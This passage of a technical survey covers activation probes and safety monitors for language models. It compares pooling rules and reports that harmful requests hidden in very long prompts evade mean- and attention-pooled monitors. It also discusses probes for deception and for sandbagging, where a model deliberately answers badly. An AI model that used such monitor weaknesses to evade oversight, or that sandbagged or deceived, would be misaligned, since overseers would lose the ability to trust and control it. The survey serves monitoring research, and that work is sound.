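ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, which keeps most of them at zero. Another design, TopK, keeps the k strongest features for each token. AdaptiveK uses a complexity probe to set k between 20 and 320, so a later probe could infer a text's complexity from the number of active features without using their content.

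A sparse autoencoder increases the number of dimensions, but most feature values are zero, so storing only the nonzero ones can take less space than storing the original vector. If 64 of 512,000 features are active, their positions and 16-bit strengths take about 280 bytes per token, while a vector with 4,096 coordinates takes 8,192 bytes at the same precision.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoder features improve probes. They used 113 classification datasets and four conditions in which better features might help: few training examples, unequal class sizes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Probes on autoencoder features did better on some individual datasets. But having more methods to choose from makes a good result more likely, so the researchers compared combinations of ordinary methods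 with combinations that also included autoencoder probes. Adding the autoencoder probes brought no consistent improvement.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), two OpenAI researchers, reached a more favourable conclusion in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They probed a version of GPT-4o for harassment, violence, wrong answers and the sentiment of film reviews. Their sparse autoencoder had about 512,000 features. They took each feature's maximum over a text's tokens, kept the roughly 1,000 features whose class means differed most in the training data, and trained a logistic probe on these. They found that these probes outperformed probes on raw activations when there wasn't enough compute to run the model again with an extra prompt. When there is enough, they recommend asking the model about the passage and probing the raw activations that follow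 the question.

The different pooling rules may explain much of the disagreement. According to Tillman and Mossing, Kantamneni and colleagues' study and another from 2025 found little or no benefit from autoencoders unless the researchers took the maximum over tokens. The same studies found that attention probes helped. The raw-activation probes that Tillman and Mossing describe used the last token, the coordinate-wise maximum or a mean, none of which involves learning which tokens matter. A comparison with attention probes would show whether the advantage comes from the autoencoder or from a better way of combining tokens.

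They also took the maximum of each feature's value before the step that sets weak features to zero, and probes on these maxima performed equally well. This suggests that sparsity isn't the main reason for the advantage. Before that step, each feature is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, so the advantage must come from the directions the autoencoder learned, or from taking the maximum along many directions rather than along the original coordinates. Repeating the experiment with random directions would help show which explanation is right.

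Learning the directions also took far more data than training the probes. Tillman and Mossing trained the autoencoder on about 144 billion tokens, while their largest labelled dataset had roughly 10,000 examples. Training on that much data is easier to justify if many probes use the same autoencoder.

Running the autoencoder can take little compute once a researcher has selected the features. At a width of 4,096, computing all 512,000 features takes about 4.2 billion operations per token, a quarter of a forward pass through a model with 8 billion parameters. TopK requires computing all of them because it keeps only the strongest. After training, Tillman and Mossing replaced TopK with a fixed threshold, so they could compute each feature independently. Computing a thousand features then takes about 8 million operations per token.

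### Comparing properties with different numbers of dimensions

The number of dimensions also matters when a study compares how strongly a network represents different properties. In their reverse-probe experiments, Shen and colleagues described each word with a 100-number fastText vector, but speech acoustics with only 25 measurements. Words might therefore seem to contribute more only because they are described in more detail.

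To test this, they used PCA to reduce the number of dimensions in the word vectors, but not in wav2vec2's activations, and again measured how much the word vectors contributed to predicting the activations.

| Components of the word vectors | Contribution, relative to all 100 dimensions |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100% |
| 25 | about 57% |
| 10 | about 29% |

Reducing the word vectors to as many dimensions as the acoustic measurements cut the vectors' measured contribution by over two-fifths. The extra dimensions may still describe real differences between words, but a ranking of words against acoustics depends partly on how the researchers chose to describe each. Shen and colleagues therefore put more trust in comparisons of the same property across models.

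They also ruled out the simpler explanation that removing a group of features hurts the regression only because it has fewer inputs. They shuffled the group's values between examples instead of deleting them, which keeps the number of inputs the same but breaks the group's connection to the activations. In the speaker experiments, the results from shuffling closely matched those from deletion.

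## Tests under changed conditions and in a deployed monitor

Most of the experiments described so far test a probe on texts that resemble its training texts. A deployed monitor has to handle prompts of any length and format, and the relevant passage can be anywhere in them. Under these conditions, the choice of pooling rule can affect performance far more than it does in PoolBench, where most rules differ by only a few hundredths of AUROC.

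### Why a pooling rule can stop working

As the earlier dilution calculation showed, averaging weakens the signal of a short passage in a long text, so a threshold set on short prompts can miss the same passage in a long one. If each token of a 200-token harmful passage scores 5 points higher than ordinary text, the mean rises by 1 point in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only by about 0.001 in one of 900,000. A threshold set 0.5 points above the mean for ordinary text would flag the first prompt but miss the second, even if the scores contained no noise.

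Attention pooling can learn to ignore irrelevant tokens, but its weights have to add up to 1. If one token's relevance score is r points above that of every other token, its share of the total weight is

e^r / (e^r + n − 1).

With a lead of r = 8 points, the share is 75% in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 0.3% in one of 900,000. Keeping it at 75% in the longer prompt would require a lead of 14.8 points, and training only on short prompts does not push a probe to learn such a large lead.

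Taking the maximum score across tokens keeps the relevant token's score however long the prompt is, but a long harmless prompt has more chances to produce an extreme score. Changes in format cause other problems, because tags or explanations add tokens to an average, and the last token may end a question in one dataset and a code file in another.

### Short training prompts, very long test prompts

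Kramár and colleagues measured how prompt length affects probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set had 3,175 examples, mostly short prompts and no long ones. The long harmless test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mainly of program code. The long harmful prompts were made in a similar way, with a short harmful request among the code.

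The team trained each design with 100 random seeds and kept the seed with the lowest error on validation data. They also set each probe's threshold on validation data, which contained only short prompts.

| Design | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
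| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Rolling-window attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Multi-head maximum | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Multi-head maximum, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

The mean and attention probes worked reasonably well on short attacks and failed almost completely on long ones. Rolling-window attention, which computes an attention-weighted average in every window of ten tokens and takes the highest, missed only 3.0% of the long attacks. On long prompts, attention pooling raised no false alarms and missed most attacks, as dilution would predict. This contradicts a passage in which Kramár and colleagues blame its problems on too many false alarms.

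However, the attention probe's design can handle long prompts. The probe did well once its training data included them, but this raised the training cost 22-fold.

The number of long attacks in the test is unclear. One appendix lists 1,718, while another gives 436 after prompts that overlapped with the training data were removed. The published miss rates all fit a test set of 231, except the rate for the probe trained on long prompts. If the test set did contain 231 prompts, rolling-window attention missed 7 and ordinary attention missed 203, a difference far too large to be chance. But the 95% confidence interval for a miss rate of 7 in 231 runs from about 1% to 6%, so the test is too imprecise to rank the best designs. The paper also combines requests at the beginning, near the end and at the very end of a prompt into a single miss rate, so the effect of position is unknown.

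Another strong design came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs found so far. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and found one that uses both the maximum and the minimum over tokens. This probe missed 4.8% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.7% of long harmless prompts. Its weights were learned from short prompts only, but the search had used some long prompts to score candidate designs, so its success is weaker evidence that a design can generalise from short prompts alone.

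A pooling rule that works when input length changes may still fail when inputs change in other ways. Rolling-window attention missed 26.3% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, a format with only 41 examples in the training data. The linear probe with a moving average missed 5.4% of them, but it flagged 75.4% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

### The price of taking a maximum

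Multi-head maximum pooling, which Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax, first passes each token's activation through a small neural network to get a vector yⱼ. Each head h has its own direction vₕ and contributes its highest token score:

S = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ).

Different heads can pick different tokens. One might respond to the name of a tool and another to a stated goal, even if the two are thousands of tokens apart.

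The drawback is that every head's maximum tends to rise with prompt length. With independent normal noise of standard deviation s, the largest of 1,000 token scores averages 3.2s, and the largest of 900,000 averages 4.8s. This increase of 1.6s per head adds up to 16s over ten heads and 32s over 20. The random variation between short prompts grows more slowly, from about 1.1s with ten heads to 1.6s with 20, because independent errors partly cancel. A threshold that allows for this variation in short prompts is too low for long ones, and adding heads makes the problem worse.

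The calculation exaggerates the effect, since the basic version of the real probe flagged only 7.8% of long harmless prompts. But the 20-head version flagged 82.1% of them, which would make it useless for prompts of this length. The 82.1% figure depends on the seed and threshold, and it fell to 23.4% when the team chose both using a different weighting of errors.

Averaging within windows before taking the maximum largely avoids the problem, because it reduces the effect of isolated extreme scores. With 20 heads, rolling-window attention flagged 1.0% of the long harmless prompts and missed 5.2% of the long attacks.

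### How the weighting of errors changes the ranking

No probe was best on every test set, so Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates into one number:

E = (5M + 2H + 50F) / 57.

M is the average miss rate over five sets of attacks. H is the average false-alarm rate over two sets of harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and F is the same rate over two sets of ordinary traffic, one short and one long. The paper's formula weights each dataset separately, but the published totals match this version, which averages within each group first.

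For the attention probe, M is 35.9%, H is 6.7% and F is 0.15%, so E is about 3.5%. Missing most of the long attacks adds only 1.5 percentage points to E. For the 20-head maximum, false alarms on long prompts account for 36 of the 38.1 percentage points in E. One extra percentage point of false alarms on long harmless prompts raises E as much as 25 extra percentage points of misses on long attacks. The team chose these weights because attacks are very rare and a monitor should almost never flag ordinary users.

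They had first given misses a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the resulting probes missed too many attacks. They published both rankings.

| Classifier | E with weights 5:2:50 | E with weights 1:2:50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 2.04% | 1.32% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 2.53% | 0.96% |
| Rolling-window attention | 2.64% | 0.88% |
| Attention | 3.53% | 0.94% |
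| Linear probe, mean | 6.18% | 1.63% |

With the lower weight for misses, the attention probe rises from eighth to third place among the 15 classifiers in both rankings, although it misses 92% of long attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash falls from first to eighth. A probe's threshold can be raised to suit the new weights, but Gemini gives a yes-or-no answer and has no threshold to adjust.

The top probes perform similarly. When the team simulated repeating the training and seed selection, rolling-window attention beat the AlphaEvolve probe in 51% of the simulations and ordinary attention in more than 99%.

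### Attention pooling on matched data

Attention pooling did much better when training and test data came from the same source. Kramár and colleagues tested their designs on public classification datasets covering truthfulness, ethics and news topics, using activations from Gemma-2-9B. In their table, the median AUROC across datasets was 0.983 for attention, 0.979 for rolling-window attention and 0.951 for an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work. The paper's text gives lower medians, but attention is still among the best.

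When test texts are about as long as training texts, the relevant tokens share attention with about as many others, so the learned weights remain suitable. Attention pooling can then combine evidence from the whole text, while a window or a maximum discards some of it. However, attention pooling beat rolling windows by only 0.004, so a researcher who expects much longer texts in use would lose little performance by choosing windows.

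In the same experiment, the team's linear baseline, a mean-pooled probe, had a median AUROC of only 0.81, far below the logistic regression's, probably because they had tuned the training settings for larger probes. Poor training may therefore have contributed to the linear probe's errors on cyberattacks, though it can't explain why the probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

### Moving averages at Anthropic

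The moving-average rule in these tests came from Anthropic. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained linear probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which asked for information about biological weapons. They trained on the mean activation of each prompt, but at test time they scored every token and updated a moving average:

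aₜ = 0.5sₜ + 0.5aₜ₋₁.

Here, sₜ is the score of token t, between 0 and 1, and the prompt's score is the highest value of the average a. If one token scores 1 and all others score 0, the average peaks at 0.5. Two such tokens in a row raise the peak to 0.75, and three raise it to 0.875. The prompt's score therefore depends on short runs of high scores and not on most of the text.

The researchers compared the probes with separate classifier models of several sizes, at false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%. The moving-average probe did better than a classifier that needed about 2% of the main model's computation, but worse than one that needed 9%. The mean-pooled probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which needed 0.6%. Since the two probes had the same training, the difference must come from how they combined tokens at test time. The team attributes the difference to dilution in long prompts,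 but does not report results by prompt length.

A third probe performed about as well as the moving average. The team added a question after the prompt, asking whether the prompt contained harmful biological information, and probed the final token. The question can lead the model to gather the relevant information at that position, but the team's illustrative estimate is that processing it takes about 3% of the main model's computation, compared with 0.1% for the moving average.

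Moving averages did worse in the tests by Kramár and colleagues, with false alarms on 13.5% of long harmless prompts. One likely reason is that the average is very short. If the noise is independent across tokens and has standard deviation s on each one, the noise in the moving average has standard deviation 0.58s, compared with 0.32s for an average of ten equally weighted tokens.

### A monitor that reads every layer

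Anthropic's next system used longer windows and all the model's layers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues joined the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one vector per token and trained a linear probe on these vectors. During training, they averaged the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens. In use, they replaced this window with a moving average, which requires storing only one number.

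The monitor has to judge a conversation while the model is still writing, but each training label covers the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% on the shared beginning. The team instead weighted the training error at each token by

wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ) / Σₖ e^(z̄ₖ),

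where z̄ₜ is the averaged score at token t. If the probe gives the harmless beginning a score of −4 and the harmful part +4, a token in the harmful part has about 3,000 times the weight. The probe can then treat the beginning as harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on false alarms.

The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to obtain harmful information, after setting its threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Averaging and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and combining them worked best. Windows of around 16 tokens gave the best results, and much shorter or longer ones did worse. The team cut these exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so the best window for very long texts could be different.

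When the probe read all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, and every probe that read fewer layers did worse. This is stronger evidence for combining layers than the prompt-injection study provided, where joining three layers gave no improvement. But it doesn't show that different layers hold different information about harm, because several layers could carry noisy copies of the same signal, and a probe that reads them all can average out some of the noise.

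The team then ran a complete monitor alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic in December 2025. The probe checked every exchange and passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier. For those exchanges, the final score weighted the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The system would have refused 0.05% of requests. These percentages don't measure how many harmful requests the system missed.

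### New sources and styles

The mean does not always do worse than other rules when conditions change. In the high-stakes tests by McKenzie and colleagues, it stayed close to the best rules on conversations that differed greatly from the synthetic training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* repeated part of this experiment with a smaller model. On data like the training data, attention had an AUROC of 0.996 and the mean 0.993. On a new set of conversations, every probe's AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.28, and the mean scored highest at 0.774, ahead of attention (0.755) and the last token (about 0.69).

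Pooling may also matter less than other choices. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes for detecting deception and found that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, much more than the training data, the layer or the pooling rule did. This percentage depends on which options the study included, and pooling would probably have mattered far more with million-token prompts.

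### A fixed answer template and two averages

A 2026 experiment shows that a change of format can have opposite effects under two pooling rules. A researcher working alone had trained deception probes on role-playing dialogues and tested them on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately answers test questions badly. In all five models, the probes ranked deceptive answers below honest ones, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273. The dialogues were free-form, whereas the test answers had a rigid structure with tags, and averaging over the whole response may have made the probes sensitive to this difference.

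For the follow-up, the researcher replaced each response with the sentence "After considering the question, my answer is …", followed by the original choice. One probe used activations averaged over the whole response in both training and testing, and another used activations averaged over the last four tokens. The researcher chose the four-token window on Llama-3.1-8B, then fixed the protocol and main comparison before running the test on Llama-3.2-3B with 912 pairs of original and replaced responses.

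| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). After the experiment, the researcher found an error in how the code had divided some training responses. Correcting it reduced the difference only slightly, to 0.395.

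Fixing the protocol in advance means the researcher could not have chosen the four-token window for its striking result on the final model. But the confirmation covers only one small model, which comes from the same family as the model used for the design and had already appeared in the original study. On Gemma-2-9B, the template hardly changed the AUROC under whole-response averaging. The interval also omits the variation from retraining the probes on other examples.

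The experiment can't isolate formatting as the cause. The template also removed the reasoning that had led to the "deceptive" label, shortened the text and always put the answer near the end. The probes for the two pooling rules were trained separately, so both the pooling and the learned direction differed. Neither probe worked well on the template, since both AUROCs were below 0.5.

The source dataset alone also predicted a question's label with an AUROC of 0.946, so a probe could succeed or fail by recognising the topic. The pattern appeared within each dataset too, but one had only 21 deceptive examples and another only 29 honest ones.

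### Detector failures and missing information

The probe's AUROC of 0.221 makes it a bad detector, but reversing its ranking would give 0.779. The pooled activations therefore contained something that separated the two groups, which could have been deception or the topic of the question.

The mean and moving-average versions of the linear probe both train on mean scores and differ only in how they combine tokens at test time. The mean version missed 99.1% of long cyberattacks. The moving-average version missed only 1.7%, though it also flagged 13.5% of long harmless prompts. A linear probe could therefore still find the attacks in the individual token vectors, and most of the failure came from averaging. It would have been wrong to conclude from the mean version's result that Gemini stops representing harmful requests in long prompts.

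The learned direction can fail in the same way. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested deception probes on three new datasets, then trained new probes on those datasets, using only 100 principal components.

| Test data | Probe from the original data | Probe trained on the new data |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.950 |
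| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The 100 components contained enough information to separate the classes in every dataset, so the reduction was not the main obstacle to transfer. The original probe had learned a direction that did not work well on the new data. The results in the second column don't prove that the model has a general representation of deception, because a probe trained on the new data can also learn cues specific to that dataset.

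More varied training data can correct such a direction. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ordinary test data failed when the writing style changed. After training on several styles, they reached 0.979 to 0.983 on styles that were not in the training data.

A successful detector may reveal little about the computation that produced the model's behaviour. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors to predict whether a user's hint or an instruction hidden in a tool's output had changed a model's answer. The monitors were small sets of extra weights that could read activations from the whole conversation. Some read the original activations. Others read activations from running the same model on a paraphrase, on the same text in a different chat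 format, or on the same conversation with an added system prompt, but still had to predict the model's original behaviour.

Monitors with the original activations had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, but the best altered version came within 0.014 of them in every test. Most of the information the monitors used was therefore available whenever the model read a similar text. The original activations helped more when paraphrasing the input changed the model's behaviour, which suggests that they also contain some information specific to the original run.

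## Interventions on directions found after reduction

A probe can detect information that the network does not use, so a held-out score cannot support the claim that the network uses that information. Suppose a network stores whether a statement is true in two coordinates, A and B, but its later layers use only A. Probes on A and B will score equally well. A researcher can find the difference only by changing the activations, because altering A changes the network's answers and altering B does not.

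### Removing, adding and replacing

Researchers change activations in three main ways. *Removal* deletes the part of an activation that lies along the suspected directions. If these are the columns of a matrix U, at right angles to each other and of length 1, the activation h becomes

h′ = h − UUᵀh.

If the model needs these directions for a task, it should now do worse. *Steering* adds a direction w with a chosen strength a:

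h′ = h + aw.

*Replacement* puts the reduced version of the activation back into the model. For PCA with mean μ and the k retained directions as the rows of W, this is

h′ = μ + WᵀW(h − μ).

If the model behaves as before, the k components contain everything its later layers needed for the tested inputs. The PCA sweeps by Kazei and others did not include this step, so they show how many components a probe needs but not how many the network needs.

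### From reduced data back to the model

A direction v found among k principal components converts to full width as Wᵀv, by the same formula as a probe's weights. Adding Wᵀv to an activation changes the retained components by exactly v. Neither adding nor removing the direction changes the discarded components, so if they also encode the property, that encoding remains after the removal.

If the coordinates were standardised before PCA, researchers converting back to the original coordinates have to divide a probe's weights by the coordinates' standard deviations but multiply a steering direction by them. They multiply the steering direction because a step of 1 in a standardised coordinate is a step of one standard deviation in the original one. With standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, the standardised direction (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 10) as a probe and (10, 0.1) as a steering direction. The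 cosine between the two is 0.02, so they are almost at right angles.

Token pooling causes a different problem. A mean-pooled direction already has as many dimensions as the network's activations, but the network computes with individual tokens, not their average. In a 400-token text, adding a vector δ to every token raises the mean by δ, and so does adding 400δ to a single token, yet the network may respond very differently. If a reply has 12 tokens and only the answer word differs between the two classes, by δ, the pooled class means differ by δ/12. Adding this difference to every token moves the answer word by only δ/12 and also moves the 11 tokens that did not differ between the classes. A study that steers with a pooled direction therefore has to state which tokens it changed.

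### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property when predicting words. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from BERT's final vectors, removed the directions the classifier relied on, and trained a new classifier on the resulting vectors. They repeated this until a classifier's accuracy was at most one percentage point higher than that of always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

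Without any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
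| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probe accuracy did not predict the effect of removal. The rank correlation between them was about 0.09 in absolute value, though with six properties it would have to reach 0.89 to be statistically significant. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because removing them did no harm even though a probe identified both far more accurately than guessing, which was right 59% of the time for each.

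The number of removed directions exactly predicts the order of the effects, so a control that removes the same number of random directions is essential. For grammatical relations, random removal did nearly as much damage as targeted removal, since both left only 30 dimensions. For the 45 parts of speech, the drop was 44 percentage points larger with targeted removal than with random removal, which is much stronger evidence that the model uses this information.

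In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Word accuracy recovered to 92.7% for the 45 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing the relations must have destroyed other information too.

The effect of removing phrase boundaries also depended on the task. Removal was harmless when BERT could see the word it had to predict, but when the researchers hid the word, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%. This drop is small, though larger than the drop to 57.3% from removing random directions.

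Later methods remove far fewer directions. Mean projection removes only the directions along which the class means differ, at most 44 for 45 classes. LEACE removes similarly few and needs only running totals. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the comparison with random removal for three properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than the original method, so that method gave no evidence that the model uses those properties. Random removal did not do more damage than either newer method.

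### Removing a subspace found with PCA

In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) removed directions they had found after PCA. They gave language models small trees with shuffled labels and asked for the shortest path between two or three nodes. They reduced the activations at the node labels in the answer to 10 principal components, which kept about 90% of the variance in most layers. One probe learned a projection to five dimensions in which distances matched the number of steps between nodes, and another learned a direction for a node's depth. They mapped both back to the full activation space and removed the combined six dimensions while the model solved the problem again.

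In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Qwen family, intervening on these directions lowered accuracy about as much as removing the first six principal components of the model's whole written reasoning. Removing the first six components of the node activations did somewhat more damage. The directions clearly matter to the output, but the comparison doesn't show that they matter because they represent the tree, since removing six directions chosen only for their variance did as much harm.

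On mathematical word problems, the same model lost 5.5% of its correct answers (about 20) when the distance subspace was removed, compared with 2.7% (about 10) when random directions were removed. The difference was much clearer in a chat model of the same size, which lost 33.8% and 6.2% respectively.

Dawes and colleagues also varied the number of principal components. Going from 10 to 50 improved the probes substantially, but removing the directions the probes found then changed the model's output scores much less. The researchers describe the removal as less targeted and suggest that larger subspaces mix relevant structure with noise. However, they measured the average size of the change, and a smaller change is not necessarily less specific.

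The amount of variance removed could explain the same result. The probes always used six dimensions. Six random directions within the first 10 components, which hold 90% of the variance, would remove about 54% of the total, while six within the first 50 would remove at most 12%. The effect could therefore be smaller with 50 components than with 10 even if the directions had nothing to do with trees. Random directions from the full width are a poor control because six of the model's 5,120 dimensions hold about 0.1% of the variance on average. A fairer control would draw six random directions from the same 10 or 50 components.

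Redundancy is another possible explanation. With 50 components, the probe may find one good copy of the tree structure while the model uses others as well. A researcher could separate these explanations by removing the same amount of variance at each setting and then checking whether a new probe can still recover the tree.

The researchers chose 10 components partly because removal had a larger effect at that setting, which is another reason for some caution. They call the setting interpretable and do not claim that 10 components capture the whole signal.

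### Do the best probes make the best steering directions?

Sadeghi and Becker compared detection and steering along a continuous range of directions,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance within the classes. With a small λ, the direction avoids coordinates that vary a lot within each class. As λ grows, it approaches the plain mean difference.

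The earlier example of two components, with class means 5 apart on the first and 0.2 apart on the second, shows why the two tasks can favour different directions. The best probe relies almost entirely on the second component because its values vary so little within each class. Adding the probe's direction therefore hardly changes the first component, where the class means are further apart.

The study covered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. Stronger steering usually has larger effects overall, so the researchers adjusted the strength of each direction until all of them disturbed next-word predictions on neutral sentences equally. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they compared positive and negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

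In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. For truthfulness, directions near the best probe steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two steered 27% to 56% better. That advantage disappeared in two of the three models when the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering, but the best probing and steering directions still differed overall.

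The result was less clear for a third concept, whether the model could reach a correct answer to a factual question. In Qwen and Gemma, steering with the probe direction increased "I don't know" answers about as much as steering with the mean difference did, so good probes and good steering directions do not always differ.

Directions transferred between models with a linear map showed a similar tendency. Probes kept 81% to 91% of their performance above chance, while the mean difference kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 cases. The maps may explain part of that loss, since they fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text.

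These experiments used last-token activations at full width, so they do not test PCA, but they suggest another reading of the H-Probes sweep. Adding components lets a probe use low-variance directions, which can improve detection while reducing the probe's influence on the output.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* also varied the pooling rule. In it, Bajwa and Poesio trained last-token, mean-pooled and attention-pooled probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, high stakes and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). They steered only with the mean-pooled and attention-pooled directions, because steering changes every token and the last-token directions come from a single token.

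Bajwa and Poesio scaled each direction so that a strength of 1 moved the average activation without the behaviour onto the average with it. In one test, the model read a transcript and answered yes or no to whether it showed the behaviour. They scored the effect on its answer so that 0 meant no change and 1 meant the full difference between transcripts with and without the behaviour. For high stakes on unfamiliar conversations, a strength of 2 produced an effect of 1.34 with the mean difference, 0.68 with the attention probe and 0.32 with logistic regression, although mean-pooled logistic regression was the best detector. The three methods ranked in the same order for deception. The layers had been chosen using the mean difference, which may have favoured it slightly.

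For sycophancy, the attention probe's direction steered most consistently. The replies differed mainly in their final words, so averaging over tokens diluted the relevant activations, as in the 12-token example. The best detector was the mean difference at the last token, with an AUROC of 0.879 on unfamiliar data. Nobody steered with that direction, so the attention probe's advantage in steering could come from its learned weights or from its focus on the end of the reply.

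In a second test, the steered model wrote its own replies and another language model rated them from 1 to 10. The two tests often gave conflicting results. The direction that scored 1.34 for high stakes raised the rating only from 1.67 to 2.38. For sycophancy, the mean difference at strength 1 moved the yes-or-no answers the wrong way (−0.53) but raised the rating from about 1 to 9.71. Those replies were rated only 2.88 for coherence, so part of the increase may reflect damaged text. Agarwal also found that pooled directions with high AUROCs often steered weakly.

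### Replacing activations with a reduced version

A reduction can preserve a model's behaviour on one set of inputs and change it on another. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small two-layer transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types. They then simplified the keys and queries, the vectors that an attention block compares to select earlier tokens, by projecting them onto their first few main directions while the model ran. They found these directions from 1,000 training sequences using singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA.

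With just four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the simplified model often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect. The retained directions captured coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. These features were often enough to find the right bracket in familiar sequences, but new ones required finer distinctions.

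In models that completed Java code, simplified attention heads also matched the originals better on Java than on programming languages the models had not seen. For repeated words, simplifying one head that copies earlier text left 75% agreement with the original on Java and 61% on the other languages. There was no such gap for more deeply nested Java code, so not every change of input exposes the problem.

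Simplification can also make a model look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues made each token read only the earlier token with the highest attention score, the bracket model did slightly better than the original at unfamiliar depths. Someone comparing only accuracy could mistake the simplified model for a faithful description of the original. Even equal accuracy does not show that two models behave alike, since two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of inputs. Friedman and colleagues therefore compared individual predictions and attention patterns.

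Fitting the reduction to more varied data might close some of these gaps, but it would not help with important features that vary little. In a later experiment from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, an easy feature still accounted for more variance than a difficult one, even when networks learned the difficult one first.

Variance measures how much an activation moves along a direction, but not how strongly the output responds. Suppose component A has a standard deviation of 10, and each unit changes the output by 0.01. Component B has a standard deviation of 0.1, and each unit changes the output by 20. PCA would keep A, which has 99.99% of the variance, although B typically changes the output 20 times as much (2 against 0.1). *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) therefore defines importance as variance times sensitivity. *Output-aware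 Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that PCA measures the loss at one layer but not how later layers amplify it.

Keeping only the directions with the most variance can discard information that a language model's output depends on. In GPT-2, two of 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance after the third block. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) replaced GPT-2's final-layer activations with their projections onto 32 principal components, which raised perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between) from 29.3 to 269. GPT-2 is not a typical case, however. In three other models whose variance was spread more widely, the directions with the most variance were roughly the ones the output depended on.

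A replacement test should also include inputs unlike those used to fit the reduction. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers should study trained models, recommends choosing inputs on which the supposed mechanism would still work but shortcuts that could imitate it would fail. For brackets, these would be new patterns whose correct answer can't be determined just from whether the depth is odd or even.

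### Damage from removal and missing effects

Removing a direction may hurt performance for reasons that have little to do with the property under study. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) removed variation along the first principal component by fixing its value, first at the average over all tokens and then at the average for each token position. The table gives the loss, the average penalty for wrong next-token predictions.

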